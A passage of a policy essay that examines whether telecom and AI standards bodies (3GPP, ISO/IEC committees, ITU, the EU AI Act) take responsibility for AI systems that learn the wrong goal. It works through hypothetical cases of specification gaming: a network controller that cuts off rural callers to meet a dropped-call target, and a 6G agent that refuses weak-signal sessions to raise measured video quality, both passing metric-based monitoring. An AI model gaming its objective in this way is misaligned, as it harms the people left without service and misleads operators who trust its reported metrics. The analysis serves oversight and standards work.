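RAN3 went furthest. In Release 18, the set of 5G specifications that 3GPP was completing when Jain spoke, it supported three uses of AI in base stations: saving energy, balancing load between cells and managing phones as they move. It specified the messages that neighbouring base stations exchange for these purposes, which include information such as the predicted number of active phones. But Jain reports that one of RAN3's principles places the AI algorithms and models, and the performance they must achieve, outside 3GPP's scope.

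The exclusion of algorithms and models is unsurprising, since suppliers compete on them and two base stations can exchange messages without running the same software. The exclusion of required performance matters more, because it means RAN3 also doesn't specify how well an energy-saving model has to serve the network's users.

SA3 studied the security of the same radio framework. It concluded that AI brought no new potential threats and that existing security methods were sufficient, so it wrote no binding requirements. That conclusion is reasonable as far as security goes, because the new messages travel over links that 3GPP already protects. SA3 did write requirements for AI analytics in the core network, the central systems that manage phones' connections. These cover who may request data, protection against tampering and users' consent. A newer SA3 study covers similar subjects. 3GPP's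 *Presentation of Report to TSG* (2026) lists consent, authentication and the protection of data in transit when phones supply training data. Even with these protections, a model can still learn the wrong thing from authentic data that users agreed to share.

SA5 is the most promising of the three. It defines trustworthiness as a concern common to training and use. Its approach lets an operator check which trustworthiness measures an AI system supports, select some of them and receive the results. SA5 has also developed ways to test models, monitor their performance in use and record their decisions.

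"Robust, explainable and fair" doesn't include pursuing the intended goal. The gas-repair agent that kept sending crews to the city centre could have explained each trip. SA5 also lets the operator choose measures according to the risk and the use, so a supplier can support all of SA5's reporting functions without meeting any particular limit.

### The 6G security study

SA3 opened its study of 6G security, TR 33.801-01, in October 2025. The first draft, 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2025), had security areas for the radio network, communication between phones and the core, and subscriber authentication. It had none for AI, although it reserved an annex for a model of the attacker.

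Huawei, its subsidiary HiSilicon and Lenovo proposed a security area for AI in a 3GPP paper, *Adding Security area for AI/ML security* (2025). The paper records that other delegates asked whether SA3 would study the "black box" of the AI model, and that the companies answered "No". They added a note calling the design and security of AI algorithms "implementation specific and out of 3GPP scope".

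This note was only the position of three companies, not a decision by SA3. The same paper also proposed to study threats "to and from" the use of AI. A delegate could argue that "from" includes an AI system that harms the network without an attacker's help.

In February 2026, fourteen organisations, including Huawei, Lenovo, Nokia and Ericsson, submitted a merged proposal, 3GPP's *SA#NEW- AI Security* (2026). It drops the note and would have SA3 study the security and privacy of any AI mechanisms that the 6G architecture and application studies define.

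That month's draft of the study included neither the note nor the AI area. 3GPP's *Study on Security for the 6G System* (2026) lists seven security areas, including data collection for security monitoring, which was added in the place proposed for AI. The correct finding for SA3's 6G study at that date is therefore "not mentioned". It would have been "excluded in writing" if delegates had accepted the first proposal unchanged.

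An AI area might make little difference to a system with a misdirected goal anyway. The network equipment maker Ericsson says threat modelling starts with what needs protection and where the trust boundaries are. An operator's own controller would normally be inside the boundary, with valid credentials and permission to do everything it does. Other telecoms bodies have also approached AI through security. ETSI has a standard for it, and ITU-T's *LS/i on SG17 new work item X.sr-taimas* (2026) announces work on the security of multi-agent systems in terminals.

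### A controller that saves energy by losing callers

A hypothetical operator runs a mobile network in a market town and the valleys around it. Base stations use a lot of electricity, so the operator buys a controller that switches cells off at night. The supplier trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each unit of energy saved and a penalty whenever more than 1% of calls are dropped. The dropped-call rate is the share of successfully started calls that are cut off.

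The valleys have weak coverage, and calls there often drop. The controller learns to switch off the valley cells, leaving the phones there without a signal. It also switches off a few cells in town, which makes the remaining ones slightly busier.

| On an average night | All cells on | Controller running |
|---|---|---|
| Calls started in town | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Dropped in town | 45 (0.5%) | 54 (0.6%) |
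| Calls started in the valleys | 1,000 | 0 |
| Dropped in the valleys | 60 (6%) | 0 |
| Measured dropped-call rate | 1.05% | 0.6% |
| Wanted calls that were dropped or could not start | 105 of 10,000 | 1,054 of 10,000 |

The measured rate of dropped calls falls from just above the operator's limit to well below it, although service is worse for callers in both places. The valley cells produced 60 of the original 105 dropped calls, so switching them off was the quickest way to lower the rate, and it also saved electricity. This is specification gaming because the operator's actual goal was for people to be able to make calls.

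If the cells were off all day, residents would complain and the operator would soon find out. If they are off only between one and five in the morning, the problem could last for months, until somebody in a valley needs an ambulance. (A phone can generally make an emergency call over a competitor's network, but only where the competitor has coverage.)

RAN3 is the natural group to ask first because it standardised energy saving. A December draft of TR 22.850, a study comparing the groups' AI work, lists average throughput, packet delay and packet loss among the information that base stations exchange under RAN3's standard (3GPP, 2025). Those averages exclude phones without a signal, so they could improve for the same reason as the dropped-call rate. RAN3 could answer that its messages carried the correct values and that the model's performance is out of scope.

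SA3 would find no attacker. SA1 could write a requirement that energy saving must not remove coverage, but its Release 18 requirements for AI covered carrying models and data quickly and reliably. SA6 would point out that no application service is involved. RAN1, RAN2 and RAN4 deal with the radio link, which a switched-off cell does not have.

SA2 is not responsible for a controller in the radio network, but it has identified a closely related problem in its core-network analytics. It measures the accuracy of these analytics as the share of predictions that turn out correct. It also defines feedback to notify the analytics function when another function has acted on a prediction, since the action may change the facts used to check that prediction. For example, if a model predicts that a valley cell will carry no calls tonight and the energy controller switches the cell off, the prediction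 is bound to be correct. SA2's definition shows that engineers can standardise a warning about this effect without standardising the model.

SA5 has the strongest case for owning the problem. Its management services could let the operator monitor the controller, review its decisions and stop it. Jain also lists coverage among the subjects of SA5's data analytics. The operator might also detect the problem with a measure of fairness that compared service in the valleys with service in town. But all of these depend on the operator choosing the right measure. An operator that chose the dropped-call rate as its objective may well use it for monitoring too, and then the controller would appear to be working well in SA5's tools.

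The failure therefore fits two of the four findings. RAN3 has excluded it in writing. SA5 has a mandate broad enough to cover it and gives operators ways to look for it, but does not require them to look. Only a requirement in SA5's work that this controller could fail to meet would overturn the first finding.

### The study that compared the groups

3GPP did check whether its groups were working consistently on AI. In August 2024 it opened a study, TR 22.850, under SA as a whole, with rapporteurs from Deutsche Telekom and the phone maker vivo (3GPP, 2024). The study covered the AI projects of Releases 18 and 19. The December 2025 draft lists 37 entries from 13 working groups, though some projects appear under more than one group.

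The first dispute was about who should define the terms. According to a 2024 3GPP paper, SA5 told the plenary that year that managing a model through its lifecycle fell within its own terms of reference. Another 3GPP paper, for the December 2024 meeting, recommended that the study introduce no new definitions, because SA delegates might lack expertise in the radio network, the core and network management. This is a serious problem for any cross-group study, because the delegates who can see every group's work may know less about each subject than the group responsible for it.

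The study nevertheless produced a common vocabulary. 3GPP found, for example, that SA5 treated "testing" as a separate stage of a model's life, while RAN1 treated it as part of training. For SA5, "re-training" meant producing a new version of a model without changing its structure, while RAN1 and SA6 used the term more broadly, for "updates". The study found no critical inconsistencies in terminology that would block managing AI across the network, and attributed most differences to the groups' working on separate subjects.

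These results were worthwhile because a supplier that tells an operator it has "tested" a model should mean the same thing in every part of the network. However, the agreed definition of testing requires only that the test data differ from the training and validation data. New data of the same kind would meet that requirement, so the language models that learned to always choose option A could have passed.

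The comparison of features was much less detailed. In September 2025 a 3GPP paper described it as still under study. Three months later, the draft noted that the SA2, SA5 and SA6 specifications included services for training models, running them and measuring their performance, and that the SA2, SA6 and RAN3 specifications included services for collecting data. But it said nobody had analysed in detail whether these services overlapped or were inconsistent.

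Three groups have services related to a model's performance, and the study did not establish how those services fit together. Each group could reasonably assume that one of the others had considered whether the performance measures were good.

Even a full analysis of overlap could have missed the energy controller. If every group leaves the behaviour of models to suppliers, the groups' positions are consistent, but no group covers that behaviour. The study also left it to suppliers, in a note calling models and algorithms "certainly implementation specific" and therefore out of scope.

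3GPP's *[Draft] LS on completion of Study on AI/ML consistency alignment* (2025), a draft closing letter, says the December 2025 plenary approved the report and a change to 3GPP's general vocabulary. It asks the groups to take the new terms into account and says no further work is planned. The attached report is version 2.0.0, a number 3GPP uses for texts presented for approval.

By contrast, the document list for the same meeting has ten items on the traffic that AI applications will generate, including competing proposals from China Mobile and a group led by Qualcomm on how to split the work between 3GPP's groups. Companies care about that question because the answer affects the design of equipment they will sell. A plenary can settle such a dispute because the interested parties bring it to the meeting, but it has no similar way to learn of a problem that every group is content to leave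 alone.

### Interoperability and the operator's responsibility

A 3GPP delegate could reasonably defend the exclusions. The organisation exists so that a phone bought in Korea works in Brazil and an operator can connect one supplier's base stations to another's core network. This requires equipment to exchange the same messages in the same way, but not to use the same algorithms. Long before machine learning, suppliers had their own methods for deciding which phone to serve next, and competition between those methods improved networks. A standard that prescribed a model would expose trade secrets and probably be out of date by the time 3GPP published it.

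On this view, the operator is responsible for what the network does. The operator chooses the controller, sets its objective and loses customers if the service is bad. National regulators supervise the operator, often through coverage obligations in its licence and rules on emergency calls. Those duties apply whatever causes an outage. 3GPP has neither the regulator's legal powers nor the operator's knowledge of local conditions.

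This is a strong argument for leaving out algorithms, and it means that the loss of coverage in the valleys does have an owner. It is a less convincing argument for leaving out required performance. A group can specify what a feature must achieve, and under what conditions, without looking inside the model. RAN4 already works on the performance part of 3GPP's project on AI in the radio link. RAN3 could do the same for energy saving, for example by requiring a supplier to show that neighbouring cells cover an area before its controller switches off the last cell there.

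In the background section of the study it completed in 2025, 3GPP calls it "vital" to bind the use of AI to principles and requirements that safeguard the system, including the ability to fall back to operating without AI whenever necessary. This concern goes beyond interoperability, because a network can behave badly even if all its messages are compatible. But the fallback only helps if the operator recognizes that it is necessary. The operator in the example could switch its controller off at any time, but the dropped-call rate gave it no reason to.

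Not every operator can easily check an AI controller alone, either. A large operator can build a simulated network and study what a controller does to people at the edge of coverage, but a small one may have only the supplier's test results. The operators' alliance NGMN has called for shared testing environments and evidence-based validation of how AI agents behave, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. This suggests that not all operators are well placed to check an agent by themselves.

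Regulators may not notice either. A regulator that checks coverage with a map of masts and their range will count the valleys as covered, because the masts are still there. To detect the outages, it would need to measure coverage at three in the morning, or require operators to report when automated systems switch off the only cell in an area.

For 5G, then, the defence shows who is responsible after people lose service, but not that anyone has to check whether a controller has learned to cut them off.

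### Agents inside the 6G core

The defence was designed for a network in which AI sits inside one supplier's equipment, or makes predictions that conventional software then uses. Companies developing 6G have proposed more ambitious uses of AI. SA1 finished its study of 6G uses in early 2026, and *Agent in 6G* (Shuang and Menghan, 2026) reports that its draft specification has six functional requirements for AI, which were still under discussion in July. Meanwhile, SA2 is studying how to put AI agents into the core network. It uses "AI agent" to mean a system that autonomously performs tasks for users, other systems or applications.

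In May 2026, SA2 advanced two competing designs, according to ABI Research's *3GPP Formalizes Two Competing Architectural Directions for AI in the 6G Core* (2026). Kheirkhah (2026), a technical director at GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, explains both in *Shaping the Future of Connectivity*.

The first design adds agents to the core as a new kind of network function. A phone or an application sends an agent an "intent", and the agent breaks it into goals, plans a series of actions and calls on existing functions as tools, including those that manage phones' movements and data sessions. The second design puts all the AI in a separate domain and keeps the functions that carry ordinary traffic deterministic. A translator passes instructions from one domain to the other.

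In a late-2025 3GPP proposal, "intent" refers to expectations, including goals and constraints, "without specifying how to achieve them". An intent is therefore an objective, like the energy controller's reward, and an agent can satisfy it in a way nobody wanted.

A core agent could do this without switching off cells. Suppose an application requests average video quality above a certain level. The agent could improve the network, or it could refuse sessions to phones with weak signals, whose poor video lowers the average. Refusing sessions is quicker and also raises the measured quality. In the first design, the agent would ask the session function to reject those phones, and the function would do so correctly. The translator in the second design could block malformed or forbidden instructions, but a request to reject a session is valid and permitted.

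The interoperability argument helps to explain why 3GPP leaves such behaviour out of its 5G standards, but in 6G it supports including it. If agents from two suppliers receive the same intent, and one improves video for everybody while the other drops the worst-served customers, an operator would not consider them interoperable. A standard format for intents is of limited use without a standard way to tell whether an agent has fulfilled one. The operator's claim to be in charge is also weaker in 6G, since the objective may come from somebody else's phone or application.

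Kheirkhah raises a related doubt about the first design. 3GPP designed its procedures for registering and finding network functions with deterministic functions in mind, so they may not suit agents that pursue goals.

SA2 has worked on how operators can control AI. By February 2026, its 3GPP working text had a solution variant covering governance, reinforcement learning, monitoring and operator control. In May the group approved text on operator control that combined 14 papers and included three agreed principles but left some points open. According to Kheirkhah, the text covers how operators configure, limit and override AI in the whole network, in one domain or in a single function. It includes fallback for when AI is disabled or underperforms, and it preserves the option of running a network without AI. Kheirkhah describes it as a kind of safety gate that every action by an AI system must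 pass, whichever design SA2 chooses.

This is the best evidence in 3GPP's work against the claim that nobody there owns an agent's behaviour. SA2 has accepted that operators must be able to overrule an agent, even without a fault or an attacker. For now the idea is only text in a study, so no supplier has to comply with it. As with fallback in 5G, somebody must also define "underperforms". The agent that rejects phones with weak signals has raised average video quality, so a gate that checks only that average will let it continue.

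SA2 could deal with this without studying any supplier's model, by requiring the fallback test to use at least one measure outside the agent's objective. For the video agent, that might be the share of requested sessions the network refuses. For the energy controller, it might be the number of calls started in each area compared with the same night a month earlier. A fall from 1,000 to zero would have stopped the controller on its first night.

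3GPP also has an unusually good opportunity to make a group responsible for checking whether an agent's measured success matches what the operator meant, because its groups' terms of reference are open to revision. At SA3's November meeting, NTT Docomo pointed out that the group's terms still referred to 5G and needed updating (3GPP, 2025). *What it did, and what the record will not say* (2026), a web account of the June 2026 plenary, quotes a draft report in which SA asked SA4, SA5 and SA6 to submit terms of reference to its next meeting and allowed SA1, SA2 and SA3 to revise theirs. SA5 would be the obvious choice, since it already manages models from training to use.

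## The international AI committee and the security and safety committees beside it

Each 3GPP group covers part of a network, and several leave the AI model to its supplier. ISO and IEC, by contrast, have a committee devoted entirely to AI. A trained model with a wrong goal should therefore be that committee's responsibility even if no other committee takes it on, and formally it is. But a requirement or test that such a model could fail is much harder to find.

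### Three mandates

The AI committee is subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) says that it develops standards that apply across industries, and that working jointly helps ISO and IEC avoid duplication and conflict. JTC 1 set up SC 42 in 2017 as a "system integration entity" for AI, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1.

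ISO gives the scope of SC 42 as "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence". The subcommittee's two specific tasks are to lead JTC 1's AI programme and to give guidance to other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. The scope has no exclusions and doesn't single out any aspect of AI. Under the ISO/IEC rule for product committees, a scope like this covers its subject in full. SC 42 doesn't deal with a product in the ordinary sense, but it would be odd to read its scope as leaving out the goals a model learns.

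SC 27, the JTC 1 subcommittee for security and privacy, dates from 1989. ISO gives its scope as "The development of standards for the protection of information and ICT" (information and communications technology). Its subjects include cryptography, identity management, biometrics and criteria for evaluating security. ISO/IEC JTC 1 says the subcommittee deals with cyberattacks, online fraud, identity theft and breaches of personal data. In nearly all of these, somebody attacks a system or mishandles information. The scope also mentions protecting the availability of information, but it would be a stretch to apply this to the energy controller that cut off the valleys, because the callers there lost a phone service while the operator's information was safe.

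SC 65A, a subcommittee of IEC's industrial automation committee, TC 65, handles functional safety. Its scope begins with "the generic aspects of systems used in industrial process measurement, control, and automation", according to iTeh Standards' *SC 65A*. It also has what IEC calls a horizontal safety function, which means that committees in other industries build on its work on the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems, including safety-related software. SC 65A is responsible for IEC 61508, the general standard that carmakers adapted into ISO 26262.

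A trained controller in a chemical plant would be safety-related software, so SC 65A's mandate covers at least some systems that could learn a wrong goal. As described earlier, the committee also tends to ask first what happens when something malfunctions.

### Liaisons and joint groups

SC 27 and SC 42 can read each other's documents, as can SC 27 and the subcommittee for vehicle electronics. SC 27's link with functional safety is weaker. ISO lists TC 65 among the committees that can read SC 27's documents, but not among those whose documents SC 27 can read. SC 65A is on neither list. Its members can presumably get security documents through TC 65, but the security specialists have no similar route to functional safety drafts.

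Committees that want to write something together need a joint working group, which ISO/IEC allow "in special cases". SC 42 and SC 65A have one on functional safety and AI. SC 42 has another with SC 40, the subcommittee for IT governance, on how an organisation's governing body should oversee AI (iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/JWG 1*). In October 2024, SC 42 also backed a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary*, 2024). SC 27 takes part in only one joint group led by another committee, and that group deals with blockchain.

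A joint project between SC 42 and SC 65A takes more steps than one between SC 42 and SC 27, because ISO administers SC 42 and IEC runs SC 65A:

1. Each committee holds its own ballot on whether to start the project. Two committees under ISO would need only one ballot.
2. The committees agree which of them has administrative responsibility, who may join, and whether to have one convenor or two.
3. The joint group writes a draft by consensus.
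4. Both committees comment on the draft, and the final version needs consensus in both.
5. National bodies vote on the result in ISO and again in IEC.

If the document fails in one organisation, the committees try to agree on what to do next. If they can't, each decides for itself. Neither committee can change the scope alone, which protects the committee that isn't in charge.

This procedure would suit a test for wrong goals quite well, since SC 42 knows about training and SC 65A knows about accidents. The difficulty comes earlier. ISO and IEC have a preliminary stage for subjects that are not yet ready to become projects, including emerging technologies, but committees may not create a new working group or joint working group for work at that stage. They can form a joint group to write a standard on learned goals once they have agreed that they want one. They can't form one to find out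 whether they need it. (A single committee can set up a temporary group to study a question, and can invite representatives from committees with which it has a liaison.)

### The duty to look for overlap

Suppose SC 42 proposes a standard test for goal misgeneralization. SC 27 might see a misbehaving agent as a security problem, and SC 65A might see it as a functional-safety problem if anyone could get hurt. The current Directives cover this situation in some detail.

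The proposer must list relevant existing documents and should explain how the new work differs from similar work, or how duplication and conflict will be minimised. If another committee's scope includes related work, "the proposed scope shall distinguish between the proposed work and the other work." The Directives add that "it is important to indicate all points of possible conflict or overlap", and the proposer must include the result of any communication with other interested bodies. The committee's chair and secretariat then assess how the proposal relates to the committee's scope and to existing work, ideally within two weeks. The proposal form also has a question about whether anyone has submitted a similar proposal to another standards organisation.

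If ISO and IEC committees disagree about who should do the work, they first try to settle it through their liaison. If that fails, experts meet with representatives of the two chief executives. As a last resort, the technical management boards decide.

No comparable procedure exists for a hazard outside every committee's scope. The closest duties are the management board's general review of new fields, the gap analysis by an evaluation group if the board creates one, and each technical committee's business plan, which must include "a prospective view on emerging needs".

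These ISO and IEC duties require people to look ahead, but neither the board nor a committee has to go through a list of known failures and check that each has an owner. Nobody has to search for matters that no committee covers, although proposers must look for work that overlaps with theirs.

This imbalance is understandable, because conflicting standards immediately cause trouble for companies that have to follow both. Checking for overlap is also a finite task, since the proposer can read the other committees' scopes, whereas a search for uncovered hazards has no obvious end. Someone would have to decide which hazards were serious enough to include, and ISO/IEC's current requirement for new work, "a substantial case for the market relevance of the proposal", was not designed for that. A company can show that customers want a common format for describing AI models more easily than it can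 show demand for a test its own model might fail.

The system therefore depends on someone noticing a gap and making a proposal. ISO expects a subject without a committee to get one the same way. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), ISO and IEC respond to needs that their members demonstrate through approved proposals, rather than setting their own agenda.

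A researcher who discovers a new kind of failure can't file a proposal alone. Proposals within an existing committee's scope can come from a national body, the committee's secretariat, another committee, an outside organisation with the highest category of liaison status, the management board or one of its advisory groups, or the chief executive. Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must then approve, and in a large committee at least five of those in favour must nominate experts to do the work. The paper on safety institutes suggests one way to shorten this process. Government institutes that test advanced models already have the technical knowledge, and they could bring it to the standards committees through their countries' delegations or develop standards among themselves.

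### A proposal that looked for gaps

SC 42 has used the form for a project that could have included all three failures from the AI research literature. In October 2024 it circulated its *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) for TS 25568, guidance on the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The proposed project leader worked at the Chinese company Alibaba, and SC 42's working group on trustworthiness would do the work.

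The proposal compares the planned document with 16 others. According to the proposal, ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, gives no sources of risk specific to generative AI, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, has no controls for such risks. It also says that existing ISO standards don't identify who is responsible for dealing with these risks. So SC 42 had noticed a problem of ownership, though more among developers, suppliers and users than among committees.

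The proposal mostly refers readers to other documents for the risks those documents cover. It points to ISO/IEC 27090 for security threats and ISO/IEC 27091 for privacy risks, both from SC 27, and to ISO/IEC TR 5469 for functional safety where it applies. This avoids duplication, as the rules intend. It also sorts risks by the three familiar questions of whether there is a malfunction, an attacker or personal data involved, and leaves the new document to deal with whatever remains.

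The remaining concerns on the proposal's list include invented facts, unethical content, copyright and excessive reliance on AI. The list omits goal misgeneralization, specification gaming and emergent misalignment. The last omission is easy to excuse because Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment only in 2025, but researchers had known about the other two for years.

The closest item on the list is SC 42's warning that people could use a system's learning from user feedback to mislead it. SC 42 adds that the same learning can bring the system closer to human preferences. The item does not cover cases like the ChatGPT update of April 2025, in which nobody was trying to mislead the model and getting closer to users' preferences was part of the problem.

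The proposed scope covers sources of risk throughout a system's life and how to analyse and treat them, and it does not limit those sources to attacks or faults. The experts who write the document could therefore still add a learned wrong goal without asking for a wider mandate. But the document would be guidance, so a company could ignore it and still meet all its binding requirements.

### Seven documents that could hold the failures

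Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists several more SC 42 documents that might deal with a misdirected system. None of the seven titles below names any of the three failures, and neither do the summaries of five of these documents in SC 42's proposal.

| Document | Committee | Nearest it comes to the three failures | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
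| ISO/IEC 23894, AI risk management | SC 42 | A general process that could include any of them | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management system | SC 42 | Controls on how an organisation designs and operates AI | Requirements for the organisation, not for what its models learn |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, functional safety and AI | SC 42 | Risk factors and mitigation where AI affects functional safety | Information only |
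| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | SC 42 with SC 65A | The same subject, with "Requirements" in the title | Requirements, in preparation in April 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | SC 42 | Keeping automated AI systems under control, whatever went wrong | Technical specification, with no test for any of the three in its title |
| ISO/IEC 27090, AI security | SC 27 | Deliberate corruption of a model or its data | Guidance, at final draft in 2026 |
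| ISO/IEC 27091, AI privacy | SC 27 | None, unless the failure exposes personal data | Guidance, a working draft in October 2024 |

Titles and summaries usually show a document's main subject but often omit its details. TR 5469 could well discuss reward hacking, since a controller that exploits flaws in its objective is an obvious danger in a safety function, but a technical report can't require a manufacturer to test for it. Because ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* points out, an outside researcher checking whether a failure has an owner may have to pay for each document.

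Under ISO/IEC 42001, the hypothetical gas company would need a process for managing the risks of its dispatch agent, and an auditor could refuse to certify it without one. But an auditor who found a sensible process, with named managers and regular reviews, would have no particular reason to ask where the leaks in the training data were. ISO/IEC 23894 could prompt a thoughtful manager to ask, but the agent would still go unexamined if neither the manager nor the auditor thought of the problem.

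TS 22440 is more promising because it is meant to contain requirements and SC 65A shares responsibility for it. It might apply to a trained controller that shuts a valve when pressure rises. But the gas company would probably regard its agent as a scheduling tool rather than part of a safety function, and might never read the document. If TS 22440 did require manufacturers to list plausible proxies and test for them, it would give goal misgeneralization an owner only in industrial safety systems.

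Controllability has the same limit as the fallback in mobile networks. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A standard that gives people a working stop control clearly reduces that risk, but the control helps only if somebody realises that the system should be stopped.

SC 27 began work on ISO/IEC 27090 in 2022, and the text had reached the final-draft stage by 2026. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a 2026 post by a security consultancy, criticises the draft for dealing largely with deliberate attacks and neglecting design flaws, accidents and harm to people outside the organisation that owns the system. It also says the draft doesn't explicitly cover the severe AI risks that more than 200 experts had assessed in a recent study. The post acknowledges that writing any standard is very hard when the process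 takes three years or more and the field changes daily.

That criticism describes the document accurately, but it is less fair as a complaint. SC 27 wrote about security threats because its mandate is to protect information and technology. If it had added a chapter on models that pursue the wrong goal, SC 42 could have objected that the topic fell within its own scope.

SC 42's position on the three failures is closest to "assigned without a requirement or test". Its mandate is broad enough to include them, but none of the seven documents from SC 42 and its neighbouring committees visibly offers a test aimed at them. If TS 22440 contains a clause that a misdirected system could fail, this finding would not hold for safety functions.

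### Agents and loss of control

SC 42 approves new projects at its plenary meetings. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists the fifteenth, in Delhi, as the latest. Governments and national bodies can influence what reaches these meetings. In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, which sorts NIST's priorities for AI standards into three tiers. The most urgent tier includes testing methods, risk management, security, privacy and incident response. Energy use, test datasets and techniques for explaining a model's decisions rank lower. The plan's summary of the tiers mentions neither loss of control nor alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what people intend.

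NIST also warned that a standard that gets ahead of the science may be unhelpful or even technically incoherent, and this applies to alignment. The warning is a good argument against a standard that claims to certify a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, as aligned, but a poor one against simpler tests. Mishra and colleagues shuffled the answers to expose the models that always chose option A. Any test laboratory could do the same, and NIST's urgent tier of testing methods could include this test.

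The more explicit recent work on agents comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes two technical reports that its security group, Study Group 17, planned to publish after meeting in December 2025. One sets out a strategy for the group to become a leading actor in AI security standards and coordinate with other organisations. The other proposes a way to evaluate the security of an AI system's data, model and environment, with indicators for each.

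ITU's plans for agents go further than either report. They include a "trust control plane", a layer of software that would supervise several AI agents and set their objectives. People would have a stop button. Trust here includes safety and resilience as well as security and privacy. ITU also wants a new approach to what agents send each other, citing problems that range from business losses to, in some cases, "an existential danger to society".

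This is the broadest idea of trust in the security groups' work, and it doesn't depend on finding an attacker. But a control plane that sets objectives could make specification gaming worse if nobody checked the objectives. For example, if a supervisory layer gave the energy controller's objective to ten controllers and measured their success by the dropped-call rate, it would report that all ten had succeeded.

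Study Group 17's influence is also uncertain. The paper on safety institutes reports criticism that ITU's procedures lack rigour and let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and says that several important participants, including major US companies, have dropped out. It considers ISO and IEC more promising venues for AI standards. If the companies that build the most capable agents stay away, few of those agents could have to meet the group's requirements, even if the requirements are good.

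### Whether security should absorb alignment

Some security specialists would give these failures an owner by widening their own field. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 experts to rank what the field should do next in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from the AI security company Irregular, the research organisation RAND and others. New AI security standards came seventh for cost-effectiveness but were not among the ten most important priorities. According to the agenda, these standards should protect against "both unintentional failures and intentional adversarial attacks". For AI agents, they should also address "task alignment" and limits on what agents may do and how they communicate.

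The experts ranked the priorities, and individual authors then wrote the details, so the mention of task alignment doesn't show that the whole group agreed on it. The paper discloses that several authors have a commercial interest. Irregular sells security assessments, and one author co-founded a company whose products detect reward hacking and misalignment. RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations with those interests in mind.

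One practical argument for this is that many security controls work even when nobody knows why a system misbehaves. If an agent has no permission to delete records, it can't delete them, whether an intruder has taken it over or it has learned that deleting records raises its score. Gekker and colleagues' definition of AI security includes using security techniques to contain and control potentially malicious agents. Another argument is that security committees can reach many companies through their existing standards. JTC 1 reports that SC 27's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 27001, ranked third in ISO's survey of management-system standards, so a new requirement attached to it would reach many companies that already pay auditors to check their security.

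The objection is that security specialists would keep only the part of alignment that resembles defence against an attacker. The agenda gives this worry some support. It suggests four projects for the new standards: a chart of which controls protect which components, protection for the text and documents an agent is working with, protection of training data and model weights, and security levels for models and research secrets. None of them would test whether an agent has learned the intended task. The agenda also calls for realistic threat models with profiles of likely attackers, and it puts its chapter on agents under the heading "adversarial pressure".

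The gas company's agent has no attacker, isn't malicious, and stays within its permissions when it sends crews to addresses. A security team could restrict its access, log its decisions and protect its training data, and the suburb would still get no crews. The European committee on securing AI, part of ETSI, has a similar difficulty. Its scope includes cases where AI is "the 'problem'", but the example it gives is AI that improves conventional attacks.

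Gekker and colleagues could answer that they ask for standards that cover accidents as well as attacks, and that their four suggested projects are only a start. They also want requirements based on measurable properties of a system, which would suit a test on situations where the goal and its proxy diverge. But a broad definition doesn't guarantee that every risk within it gets attention, as the FDA's early neglect of attackers showed. A security standard with "task alignment" in its scope could leave out wrong goals in the same way, and other committees would assume the subject was already covered.

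Containment and alignment need different skills, so dividing them between committees seems better than giving both to the security committee, SC 27. SC 27 is well placed to write requirements for permissions, monitoring and isolation, which limit the damage an agent can do. SC 42 is better placed to require a test of what the agent has learned, with SC 65A involved where people could be hurt. If SC 27's experts find that an agent can pass every security check and still do the wrong job, the Directives already allow SC 27 to propose the missing test to SC 42.

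## The European AI Act: one law, several standards committees and the AI Office

ISO and IEC wait for somebody to propose a standard, and companies are usually free to ignore it. The European Union sets legal requirements first, through its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission then asks standards bodies for standards that cover all of those requirements, so somebody has to look for gaps, at least between the standards and the law. A failure that the law describes poorly can still be missed.

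The Act will regulate "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants, mainly through standards. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, with the help of a Code of Practice. The Code names loss of control as a risk that developers of the most capable models must assess. None of the bodies in the earlier cases had required companies to look for it.

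### From legal requirement to harmonised standard

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for high-risk systems, and many are general. Article 15 calls for an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but gives no figures. Companies are meant to find the methods in harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Before citing a standard, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company can comply in another way but must document how.

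The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) instructs CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to ensure "full and comprehensive coverage" of the requirements. Each standard must also have an annex that links its clauses to the Act and identifies any relevant requirements the standard leaves out. The ISO/IEC rules are laxer because they let a committee exclude a topic that no other committee has taken on.

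Another instruction could discourage new tests. The standards must reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. A drafter could cite that definition to oppose a test for goal misgeneralization, although a test as simple as shuffling multiple-choice answers doesn't require experimental science.

### The ten topics

The request covers ten topics. Most are named after a property of the system or a task for its provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The articles cited below follow the request and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act.

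| Topic | Article | Where a wrongly learned goal could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | Foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Datasets | 10 | Assumptions about what the data represent |
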